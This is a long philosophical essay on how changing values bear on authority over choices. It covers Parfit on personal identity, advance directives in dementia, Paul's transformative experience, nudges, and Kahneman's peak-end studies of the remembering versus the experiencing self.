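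Some of the example's appeal may come from sympathy with the peasants. Suppose instead that the young man was a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and that he became a socialist in middle age. His values would have changed just as much, but fewer people would think she had to keep the land from the peasants out of loyalty to the man she married.

The young man's right to the land is also in doubt. Parfit finds it plausible that people's promises can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man counts as someone else, the young man seems to have given away an estate that he didn't yet own and that another man would otherwise have had. Treating the two as different people stops the older man from releasing the wife from her promise, but it also weakens the younger man's claim to decide what happens to the land.

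### Caring for a later self and ruling one

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer fifty years later. If the boy has only weak ties to the old man he will become, it is harder to call him irrational. Parfit thinks we can criticise him on moral grounds instead, because people shouldn't do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

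Treating a future self like another person also limits what the boy may decide for him. People must not injure strangers, but they don't normally get to choose a stranger's politics or religion. So the boy should protect the old man's lungs without trying to control his opinions. The old man has little more right to demand that the boy live by his values than any other seventy-year-old does.

Parfit also discusses a child who must endure some hardship for his own greater benefit as an adult. Most people think the fact that the child himself will benefit helps to justify the hardship. On the Complex View, this fact justifies it less, because the child's connections with the adult weaken during adolescence. Parfit sees two possible responses. One is to demand fairness between the parts of a life, as people do between different lives, which would protect the child. The other is to conclude that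 who receives a benefit matters less than people think. Parfit thinks his account better supports the second response, which is close to utilitarianism. Neither response gives the adult's preferences authority over the child's.

### Discounting by connectedness

Proximus cared less about later pains simply because they were later. Parfit's account gives a better reason to care less about the distant future, which is that people have weaker connections to the selves who will live in it. Pettigrew accepts this reason and says it fits how he feels about his own future selves. He doesn't think the risk of dying before then can explain most discounting. If it did, someone who preferred one block of chocolate today to two in a week would have to think they had a 50% chance of dying that week.

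Arif Ahmed has objected that people who discount in this way can be exploited. Many of the links between a person now and the same person an hour from now are short-term memories, such as having just scratched their nose, and these soon fade. Most links that last a year, such as character traits and important memories, will last another hour. So connectedness falls steeply at first and then levels off, and discounting that tracks it will do the same.

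Suppose a man gives chocolate eaten today a weight of 1, chocolate tomorrow 0.6, chocolate in thirty days 0.40 and chocolate in thirty-one days 0.39. (These numbers are invented.) Each day he applies the same weights, counting from that day. He has a voucher for three blocks in thirty days and can swap it for one for four blocks the day after. Today the three blocks are worth 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 and the four are worth 4 × 0.39 = 1.56, so he will give up a little chocolate to swap. Thirty days later the three blocks are worth 3 × 1 = 3 and the four are worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so he will give up a little more to swap back. He ends up with his original voucher and less chocolate. If his weights fell by the same proportion with each day of delay, his preference would never reverse.

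Ahmed assumes that rational people discount the future in the same pattern from every date. Pettigrew disagrees, because a woman may be more connected to her next-day self on the day her child is born than on an ordinary day. But someone's days might all be ordinary, so he accepts that some people who discount by how connected they are to their later selves can be exploited.

He denies that this makes them irrational. In his example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. Someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon may pay to get the *Hamilton* ticket and pay again to switch, when they could have had the *In the Heights* ticket for free from the start. Anyone who changes their preferences is open to such losses. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would have prevented this loss, but if the friend had made no second offer, it would have led to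 the wrong choice by the person's actual morning preferences.

This reply works better for theatre tickets than for chocolate. The theatregoer's selves disagree about which show is better. The chocolate eater's selves all prefer more chocolate, yet the trades leave him with less. But he can avoid this loss if he predicts that he would swap back and so refuses the first trade. Ahmed's objection therefore gives him a good reason to plan ahead, but a weaker reason to think his discounting is irrational.

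Pettigrew also counts similarity of values as part of connectedness, partly because weighting all selves equally can favor giving in to oppression. Suppose a woman can either campaign against oppression in her society or learn to approve of it. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves all value the result at 4. If she gives in, her past and present selves value the result at 2, but her future self values it at 9. The averages are 4 and 4.33, so with equal weights she should give in. Giving less weight to a self with very different values can avoid this result. But then the more strongly Fernando's retired self opposes giving to charity, the less his opinion counts, and he could reasonably complain that he loses influence by disagreeing.

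### Directives that may govern someone else

Severe dementia can destroy most of a person's psychological connections. If identity depends on psychological continuity, and dementia destroys enough of it, the person who signed an advance directive no longer exists. The directive would then control what happens to someone else. Rebecca Dresser was the first to formulate this objection. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Allen Buchanan called it "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

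Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, defends a compromise on how much continuity identity requires. He argues that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no new person whose rights could compete with the signer's wishes. He and Dan Brock later argued that people have something like a property right over the non-person they become, as they do over their corpse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this controversial where the successor is conscious. A patient with dementia, unlike a corpse, can suffer or enjoy music.

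DeGrazia denies that human beings are essentially persons. He thinks someone can stop being a person and still exist, just as a teacher can stop being a teacher and still exist. If so, the patient may be the same individual who signed the directive. But someone who thinks identity depends on psychology can answer that such a drastic change ends one individual's existence and begins another's. To rule that out, DeGrazia needs an account on which identity doesn't depend on psychology.

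Jeff McMahan accepts that the patient is the same individual, but thinks people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological connections to those times weaken. On this view, the interests of signer and patient are almost as separate as those of two people. McMahan still sides with the signer, because her interests belong to the longer, more unified and rational part of the life, and because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on. Jaworska thinks the patient's interest in surviving can outweigh the signer's interests, since a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

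The Dutch euthanasia case shows how hard it can be to measure connectedness. The patient, whom Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, no longer recognised herself in the mirror, but much of her character and her attachment to her husband remained. She had spent her working life with children, and in the nursing home she handed out tasks to the other residents and became upset when they didn't comply. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. Parfit thought changes of character mattered more than loss of memory in deciding what a convict deserves, but he gave no general rule for weighing the two.

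Wijsbek and Nys treat the signer's authority as a separate problem from personal identity. Even if Mrs Cornel was the same person throughout, someone still had to decide whether her earlier wishes should prevail over what she wanted in the nursing home.

### Duties to a future self

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, agrees that people care less about future selves to whom they feel less connected, but she doesn't think they may discount those selves' claims. Someone who injects a man with a virus that will kill him in fifteen years violates his future self's right to life, even though that self doesn't exist yet.

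She argues that people have a duty to preserve their future self's ability to act on whatever principles that self holds. The duty covers things that almost any way of life requires, such as health, education, income and basic freedoms. A girl training to be a professional athlete may continue, but she should also get enough education to take up another career if she later loses interest in sport. The girl doesn't have to keep every option open or follow values she may acquire later, and her later self is free to abandon her earlier plans.

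A traditional objection to duties to oneself is that people could release themselves from them whenever they liked. Viganò adopts Paul Schofield's answer that only the later self could grant the release, and that self isn't there yet when the duty has to be fulfilled. The athlete at sixteen can't get permission from her forty-year-old self, although that self may later forgive her.

By Viganò's standard, Fernando can probably sign, because losing a tenth of his pension should still leave him able to live by his new values. Giving away the whole pension would be much harder to justify. Viganò doesn't fully list what people must preserve, so cases in between are difficult to judge. The duty she describes protects the later self's freedom without giving its preferences authority over the earlier self's choices.

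### If the two selves are one person

Joseph Butler argued in 1736 that if people were successive selves, it would be a mistake for them to hold themselves responsible for what they did yesterday or to care what happens to them tomorrow. He thought this absurd, and defenders of the Simple View agree with him that a person remains strictly the same throughout life. But Parfit points out that we can imagine future people connected to us to every possible degree. On the Simple View, each of them must be either wholly the same person as us or someone else, so a very small difference in connection could determine which.

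Christine Korsgaard, replying to Parfit in 1989, argued that people don't need a further fact to regard themselves as one agent. Someone torn between two desires has only one body to act with, so they must settle on one course of action. They must also see themselves as persisting, because friendships, careers and most other things worth pursuing take time. A student preparing for an exam must think of herself as the person who will take it. This is a good reason not to treat one's future self as a stranger, but it doesn't favour the earlier self's plans. Parfit's middle-aged nobleman also needs a coherent life, and he could have one by giving up socialism.

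If the two selves are one person, some claims about authority fail. The nobleman's wife can't refuse to release him by saying she made her promise to someone else, and no one can object that Margo's directive governs a stranger. A benefit in old age can also compensate for a sacrifice in youth, because the person who made the sacrifice receives the benefit.

Philosophers who agree that the later self is the same person still disagree about which values should guide a choice. As Viganò explains, David Brink thinks people usually remain the same individual when their values change, partly because they usually begin the change themselves. He thinks they should act on the more worthwhile values, even if they don't hold those values yet. Dale Dorsey also treats the person as a single unit, but he thinks prudence can require people to complete projects they have given up, if the benefit to their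 other selves outweighs the harm to the present one. So Brink could advise Blandine to study physics while Dorsey advised her to join the band.

Evidential authority depends little on identity. If the middle-aged nobleman understands the estate better than he did in his youth, that is a reason to listen to him whether or not he is the same person. Practical authority depends on identity more, because people may usually change their own arrangements but not other people's. But if he is the same person, he had the right to make the arrangement when he was young and has the right to reconsider it now. He can release his wife from her promise, but she must still decide whether to consent to revoking the document.

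## Choices that change the values by which they are judged

Parfit's nobleman lost his ideals gradually, without ever deciding to give them up. But someone considering having a child or joining an army can often foresee that it would change their values, and has to decide whether to bring that change about. If they go ahead and later approve of the choice, they will be judging it by values they acquired as a result.

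L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty, that people may have no idea beforehand what their new life will be like. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and now drink the blood of cows and chickens. The friends love being vampires and would never go back, but they can't explain what it's like to a human. Paul thinks relying only on what they say would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

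### What only experience can teach

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it alters their point of view enough to change their core preferences or what it is like to be them. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes both definitions from Paul's book. A first taste of durian teaches people something but rarely changes their lives. Falling in love for the first time, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, can do both. And if Aneri had worked for years as a clerk in a police station, she might know very well what police work is like and still expect the work to change her values.

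Paul takes her model of epistemic transformation from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves the room, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, adds that until then Mary can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. She then argues that people who have never had a child are in Mary's position:

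1. To choose rationally by expected value, a person needs at least a rough value for each possible outcome.
2. Prospective parents usually try to choose by what having a child would be like for them, so the value of the outcome depends mostly on that.
3. Nothing else they have experienced is enough like having a first child to show them what it would be like.
4. They therefore can't know the value of that outcome, even roughly.
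5. If they make up a number, they have no evidence for it, so a decision that relies on it isn't rational.

The argument applies equally to people who decide against children because they expect to dislike parenthood, and even to people who guess correctly, since they had no grounds for the guess. Paul accepts that when people who can't have children grieve because they think they have missed an experience they would have valued, their grief isn't rational. She doesn't think it is wrong or blameworthy.

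Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help, because they also require values. Under the maximin rule, for example, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in the American Midwest can use it to choose steak over seafood, because they have eaten good and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it doesn't know how bad the worst outcome of trying it would be.

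People could ignore their own expectations and go by how parents in general fare. The research Paul reviewed was mixed, but on balance it didn't show that parents had higher well-being than other people. Paul thinks following the averages would lead to bizarre decisions. Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would have to stay childless. If the averages favoured parents, Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, would have to have a child.

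Paul proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they'll become. A prospective mother would ask whether she wants to find out what life with a child is like and what she would come to care about. Such discovery can have value even if the experience turns out badly. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as writing that there is revelation even in choices that lead to hardship.

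The proposal leaves the decision with the earlier self, because the wish to discover something is one she has when she chooses. If the mother turns out to be unhappy, she has still made the discovery she chose to make. But few people want to discover what heroin addiction is like, presumably because they have good evidence that it would be terrible. If that evidence can count against addiction for people who have never experienced it, it is unclear why similar evidence can't count for or against having a child.

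### Learning from other people's experience

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is as mysterious as Paul claims. Before she had a child, she had sometimes felt almost parental towards a sister seven years younger. She had also watched a close friend raise a baby, and had loved the baby herself. Motherhood felt much as she had imagined it would. She couldn't have known whether she would have a baby who slept well or suffer from postpartum depression, but she could know a great deal about what each would be like.

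She also argues that people can learn how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like. In her example, many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected and are glad they opened it, and their lives seem more fulfilling afterwards. It would be rational to open the box, just as it would be rational to leave it shut if everyone reported a horrible experience and seemed less happy from then on. Similarly, a woman called Cecile, who can't imagine being a parent, can ask parents and childless people what has been good and bad in their lives.

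Paul comes close to conceding the point. She says that someone whose perfect physical duplicate had a child and reported back could use the duplicate's values in deciding whether to have one. She dismisses this as science fiction, but it implies that testimony could supply the missing numbers if the witness were similar enough. The dispute is then about how much a person can learn from witnesses who are less like them.

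Harman recognises that parents may say their lives are better only because they can't wish their children away, so she advises Cecile to ask for their reasons. Cecile should discount a mother's verdict if it rests mostly on the fact that she wouldn't otherwise have her son, but can give it more weight if the mother has compared what she gained with what she gave up.

This advice works best when Cecile and the mother value the same things. The people who opened the box seem more fulfilled by the standards of those who haven't. If the box had made them care only about collecting bottle tops, their enthusiasm would persuade few others to open it. The vampires' testimony has this problem even if they are completely honest.

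### Calculating without knowing

Another reply to Paul is that rough descriptions of the outcomes may be enough. A person who has never eaten durian can still consider two outcomes, that it tastes delicious and that it tastes disgusting. Paul answers that they also need to know how intense the delight or disgust would be, and that they can learn this only from experience.

Pettigrew and others answer that a person can treat the intensity as another thing they are uncertain about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diner gives pineapple a 5 and thinks durian will turn out to be worth either 9 or −4. If the two values are equally likely, durian has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5, so the diner should order pineapple. Durian is better only if the chance of liking it is above 9/13, or about 69%. The same method works with more possible values.

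The diner still needs a basis for these probabilities, and Paul doubts that prospective parents can reasonably narrow down the possible values. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can often learn enough from similar experiences. A man who has looked after a sick relative, for instance, knows something about broken sleep and being needed.

Paul also objects that a decision based mainly on statistics would be inauthentic, because people want to choose their future from their own point of view. That is a reason to dislike such a decision, but it does not obviously make the decision irrational. People consult survival rates before an operation and still feel that the choice is their own.

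Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently. She thinks people may base a decision on a probability only if they know it, and that confidence isn't enough. A woman may be 70% confident that she would value motherhood because 70% of women like her do. But if she can't rule out being unusual in some important way, she may not know that the chance is 70% in her own case. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, rejects this defence, partly because it abandons much of what was distinctive about Paul's challenge. Moss's worry could apply to a patient choosing a drug based on trial results, even if neither the illness nor the cure involved a new kind of experience.

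These replies make it hard to believe that prospective parents have no information to use in the calculation, but they only address ignorance about what parenthood would feel like. Someone who could predict every feeling they would have as a parent would still have to decide whether to judge those feelings by their present values or by the values they would have then.

### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about this problem well before Paul. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. Picking one of several identical tins of soup is too small a decision for the theory, because the shopper has no preference between them. Some decisions are too big for it, because they change the person who makes them.

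She calls it opting when someone knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will transform them, and remains aware of the life they turned down. In her earlier essay *Opting*, she contrasts this with converting and drifting. A convert undergoes a dramatic change of outlook, while someone who drifts never faces the decision as a whole. A couple might drift into a lifelong commitment through a series of middle-sized choices, such as renting a flat together, then getting a dog and a joint mortgage.

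Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He was now content to have the parental preferences he hadn't wanted before the birth. His prediction was correct, so he can't now say he was misinformed about how dull he would be.

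The man had consistent preferences before his child's birth and after it, but the two sets conflict. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that the usual idea of a rational decision applies to such a choice. Pettigrew thinks the man could still choose rationally by averaging the values of his different selves.

### Nudges that produce their own approval

Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, that people must end up better off as judged by themselves, works well when preferences are stable. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes cases in which people already know what they want, such as finding the right airport gate, from those in which they struggle with self-control. A sign helps travellers find the gate, and a smoker who has been trying to quit will probably be grateful for a warning. But people may also be content with the results of any of several quite different nudges,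 or have preferences that the nudge itself produced.

Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein. An employee's default health plan is the cheap Bronze one, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, the default is the expensive Gold plan and she prefers that, so she will approve of whichever default her employer picks.

A nudge can also change someone's values, not just their opinion of their insurance. Suppose a careers website lists policing first, and Aneri applies because of this. Ten years later she values order and conformity, loves her job and is glad the website steered her towards it. If it had listed conservation first, she would have kept her love of independence and been just as glad of the nudge. The government could use the website to fill whichever job was short of recruits, and the nudge would pass the test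 every time.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test indeterminate in such cases. They think that asking which choice makes people's lives go better might settle the matter, although very different lives may be impossible to compare. That standard would also weaken one of the test's main attractions, that it leaves the final judgment to the people affected. If officials decide that conservation is better for Aneri, they are no longer relying on her opinion of her own life.

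In a later paper on nudging, Pettigrew looks for a replacement based on his weighted average. It would judge a nudge by the values of all the person's selves, so that the values the nudge creates aren't enough on their own to justify it. On the earlier numbers for Aneri, policing scores lower than conservation if her present and later selves get equal weight, so the website shouldn't steer her towards policing.

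This test gives Aneri's present values some protection, but policing would still pass if her later self were given enough weight. If the government chooses the weights, it can choose ones that suit it. If Aneri chooses them, the website has to find out her weights, how her values would change, and how to compare values across her selves, which even she would struggle to work out.

The averages also don't distinguish between ways of influencing a choice. Policing would get the same score whether officials blackmailed Aneri into applying or put it at the top of a list, provided she later enjoyed the job just as much. Pettigrew could add Aneri's dislike of blackmail to the calculation, but after ten years in the police she might not mind it any more. A ban on manipulation would be more reliable because it wouldn't depend on what she came to think.

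### Regretting it either way

A choice can also give someone the values by which they later judge it a mistake. Suppose a woman wants to write a novel and spends ten years learning how and writing it. By the time she finishes, she has become such a demanding reader that she finds her book clumsy and wishes she had spent the time on something else. If she had never started, she would have kept her old standards and regretted not writing it.

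Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at thirty she gives a life with the novel a 7 and a life without it a 4. At forty, if she has written it, she will give the life with it a 3 and the life without it a 5. If she hasn't, she will still give them 7 and 4. She will therefore wish she had made the other choice whatever she does, so she can't decide by trying to avoid regret. Bricker's method compares the value she would give each life while living it. If we count only the years after the decision, writing scores 3 and not writing scores 4, so by this method she shouldn't write the book.

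That seems unfair to the novel. Writing it made her a better judge of novels, which is partly why the choice to write it scores lower. If she always wanted to write good dialogue and can now hear that hers is wooden, she has learned something her younger self would have wanted to know. But at thirty she may have wanted above all to tell an exciting story, and at forty care only about style. If the book is as exciting as she had hoped, her regret doesn't show that she failed at what she set out to do.

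A writer whose standards rise while she writes a book may later regret the book. Her regret doesn't show that she would rather have remained an undemanding reader. She may be glad of her higher standards and still dislike the book. Comparing her ratings of the book under her old and new standards leaves out how much she values what she learned.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a simpler case from the children's novel *The Phantom Tollbooth*. Milo, a boy, wants to be out of school whenever he is in it, and in school whenever he is out. Howard doesn't think this makes Milo irrational, since both options may be bad. To decide whether to go to school, Milo can ask what it is good for, but he can't rely on predicting which choice he will wish he had made.

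### Choosing for a child

Parents who make a child take hated piano lessons often say the child will be glad of them one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described such decisions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. Howard asks when this prediction makes it morally permissible to treat the child this way, even if it is not the best decision.

For the wager to succeed, the child must later think the decision was justified, not just like the result. A father might gamble his daughter's small college fund on slot machines and quadruple it. She could be delighted with the money and still think he was wrong to risk the fund.

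Even full approval afterwards may not justify a change. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards she endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. If the psychiatrist says that her approval justifies the treatment, and that she approves because she had the treatment, he has explained what caused her approval without justifying anything. Howard agrees but thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss later approval, because the patient might gradually develop values she can defend with independent reasons, and all values have causes.

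Howard's most disturbing example is a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown seemed entirely grateful. A prediction of gratitude cannot be enough to justify a decision, because it would not have justified breaking a child's legs.

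Howard thinks the father's mistake was to consider only the future in which he breaks the boy's legs. In that future, the son has fewer options and may have talked himself into being content with them. Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously come to want what they can still have. The father can't tell in advance whether his son's gratitude will be adaptive in this sense. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, the boy will reasonably be glad of that too, and he won't have lost any options. Considering both futures therefore supports leaving the legs alone.

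Howard proposes that, in clearer cases, a decision is justified if the person it affects will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman considered a similar principle for a person's own choices. Howard doesn't compare how strongly the person would approve in each future, because the decision helps determine the values behind that approval.

The rule doesn't settle what the parents of a deaf baby should do. Their son will probably be glad of their choice whether he gets cochlear implants or grows up deaf, and Howard thinks he could be reasonable in either case. Unlike Harman, she doesn't assume that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and she thinks the parents can reasonably deny that deafness in itself takes away worthwhile options. The two choices may still not be equally good, and the parents have to decide on other grounds, such as the risks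 of surgery and the child's access to language.

Howard's rule depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Suppose the Fratellini boy grows up among limping clowns who teach him that only a clown's life is worth living. He might be glad if his father broke his legs and bitterly regret it if his father didn't. To reject the father's decision, Howard would have to show that one of these attitudes is unreasonable, or appeal to the boy's right not to have his legs broken. That right seems a better objection, because his father can't remove it by shaping the boy's attitudes.

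### Learning and being remade

Harman separates new information from a change in what it is reasonable to want. Someone about to drink what they think is water will stop wanting it when they find out it is bleach, but they preferred water to bleach all along. Similarly, a person who tries durian and hates it has learned something about breakfast that they already cared about. Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father learned what life with a child was like, but he also stopped minding that he was boring, without learning anything new about how boring he was.

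A person's later judgment has evidential authority only when it reflects learning, which means that it answers a question their earlier self already had, by standards that self already accepted. To the extent that the standards themselves have changed, the person has been remade instead.

It would be easier to distinguish learning from a change in values if people could get the information first and see whether their old values led them to the same conclusion. Paul's examples show why this may be impossible. If a woman can learn what it is like to love her child only by loving one, the experience that informs her may also change what she wants. Her ability to give reasons for her new view isn't enough to show that she reached it by learning. Rawls's patient might also be able to give reasons, and they might persuade her only because of values the treatment gave her.

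A person's later approval of a choice is evidence that it was good by her earlier standards only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose her friend thinks there is an even chance that the choice was good by those standards. If she would be glad of it 90% of the time whether it was good or bad, the friend should leave the chance at 50% after learning that she is glad. If she would be glad of 90% of good choices but only 30% of bad ones, the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Love for a child makes the first pattern more likely, and so does a job that teaches people to value what it offers.

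More specific questions can get around some of this. A father may be glad of his child whatever happened, but he can still report that he lost touch with his friends or that he minded the broken sleep less than he expected. A man considering having children can use those answers without sharing the father's view of what matters. If he asks only whether it was worth it, the answer will depend on how much a parent cares about friends and sleep.

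## The experiencing self and the remembering self

A father who says he minded the broken sleep less than he expected is recalling nights from years ago, when he was barely awake. He may be wrong about how much he minded, even if he values sleep as much as he did before his child was born. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began studying errors of this kind in the early 1990s. In his terms, the father's experiencing self lived through those nights and his remembering self is now rating them.

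The experiencing self and the remembering self are the same person, as are the earlier and later selves. The remembering self always comes later, but sometimes only by a few minutes, so the person's values have little time to change. Kahneman's experiments therefore test how reliable hindsight is when the person judging an event still wants what they wanted during it.

### Adding up the moments

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An economist who judged the toasters only by his choices would conclude that they were equally good for him.

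Economists usually mean by "utility" the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Kahneman and his co-authors call this decision utility, and contrast it with pleasure and pain, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. They measure pleasure and pain in two ways. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's later rating of the whole episode. Anyone who has the moment-by-moment reports can also work out the episode's total utility:

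U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t), the instant utility at time *t*, is positive for pleasure, negative for pain and zero for neither. U is the area between the graph of u(t) and the zero line, with area below the line counted as negative.

The paper derives this kind of sum from three conditions:

- Adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Making a moment feel better never makes the episode worse.
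- Replacing part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after.

These conditions allow some rescaling of the reports before adding them. Adding the raw numbers also requires a scale with equal steps, so that going from 2 to 3 means as much as going from 7 to 8. In either case, the order of the moments doesn't affect the total, so an hour of pain followed by an hour of pleasure has the same total as the reverse.

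People don't rate experiences this way. Varey and Kahneman showed participants a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. The totals below assume that discomfort stayed at each rated level for five minutes.

| Ratings | Total discomfort | Average of the worst and last ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | (2 + 5 + 8) × 5 = 75 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
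| 2, 5, 8, 4 | (2 + 5 + 8 + 4) × 5 = 95 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The second episode contained everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, but participants judged it much less unpleasant. Their judgments fit the peak-end rule. People rate an episode roughly by averaging how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and they largely ignore how long it lasted.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

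*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would follow this rule when the pain was their own. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each did two trials. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C without telling them. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. Half of the students did the short trial first. All of them used a dial during both trials to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

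The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, although anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short trial. The researchers then repeated the experiment without the dial, in case using it had drawn attention to the worst and last moments. Of the 37 new participants, 24 chose the long trial.

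Most of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they also tended to say that it had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues call this "simply wrong", since the long trial included all the pain of the short one and more.

The researchers looked for a good reason for the students' choice and didn't find one. Nobody described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, everybody pulled their hand out as soon as they could, and the relief afterwards was greater after the short trial. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water. They didn't test this, but most people would probably have taken the towel.

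### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor left the camera's tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. Patients rated their pain every minute and didn't know which version they were having.

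The last few minutes hurt less in the extended group, at 1.7 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards, the extended group also rated the total discomfort of the procedure lower, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9.

The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people will accept more pain for a better ending. The extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying average length by average pain gives a rough total of 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other, which gives no sign that the extended group suffered more. Patients' later ratings also correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their pain in the last three minutes (0.33), and only very weakly with the length of the procedure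 (0.10).

The researchers also examined whether a better memory would make patients more willing to come back. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the extended group had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they needed this one and whether it found anything abnormal, the researchers estimated that the extension raised the odds of returning by 41%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 96%. Nearly all of the gain came from patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, 43% of whom came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes the return rates as significantly higher, but this is true only of the adjusted result.

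### Where the rule holds

Later research mostly supports the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a large peak-end effect, much stronger than the effect of duration. However, the average of the whole experience predicted people's ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

The peak-end rule may not apply to small pleasures. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that someone who gets a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one will be less satisfied than someone who gets only the first. The experiments found no such effect at any age.

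*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rule holds in everyday life, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people who recorded how they felt several times a day for four weeks. When these people later rated their well-being, their best, worst and most recent experiences counted for more than they would in a simple average. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question, and extreme or recent weeks mattered more than single moments.

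The rule also weakens with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a 2026 study, cites evidence that peaks and endings stop influencing ratings somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. After that, people rely more on their general knowledge of what such events are like. The study also cites research in which people's ratings of ordinary days mostly followed the day's average and depended little on how the day ended. So the father is probably judging his broken nights by a general idea of what new parents go through, not by how the last night went. That general idea may not fit his own case.

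### The self that feels the pain

The simplest argument for the experiencing self is that it bears the pain. A fond memory of the long trial doesn't make the extra 30 seconds hurt any less. The students had been through both trials within the hour, so by Mill's standard they should have been excellent judges, but most of them chose the one with more pain.

Doctors could improve a patient's memory of a procedure by adding a few minutes of milder pain. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this if asked beforehand, but their results suggest that most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. People usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description, but the experienced patients would be relying on a faulty evaluation. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count.

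Armitage argues that doctors shouldn't prolong a procedure to improve the patient's memory of it without telling the patient, because most patients would consider the extra pain important. Telling them might spoil the effect, but nobody has tested whether it does. Armitage also argues that doctors can't defend the extra pain as a side effect, because it would be their means of improving the memory.

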